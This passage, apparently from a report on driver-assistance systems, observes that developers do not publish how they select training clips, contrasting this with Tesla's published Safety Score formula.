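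No developer seems to have published its complete criteria for selecting training clips for a system on sale, or how many clips it kept and dropped. Tesla publishes the full formula for its Safety Score, so customers can see how a hard stop affects their score, but not whether Tesla would consider the clip of that stop fit for training.
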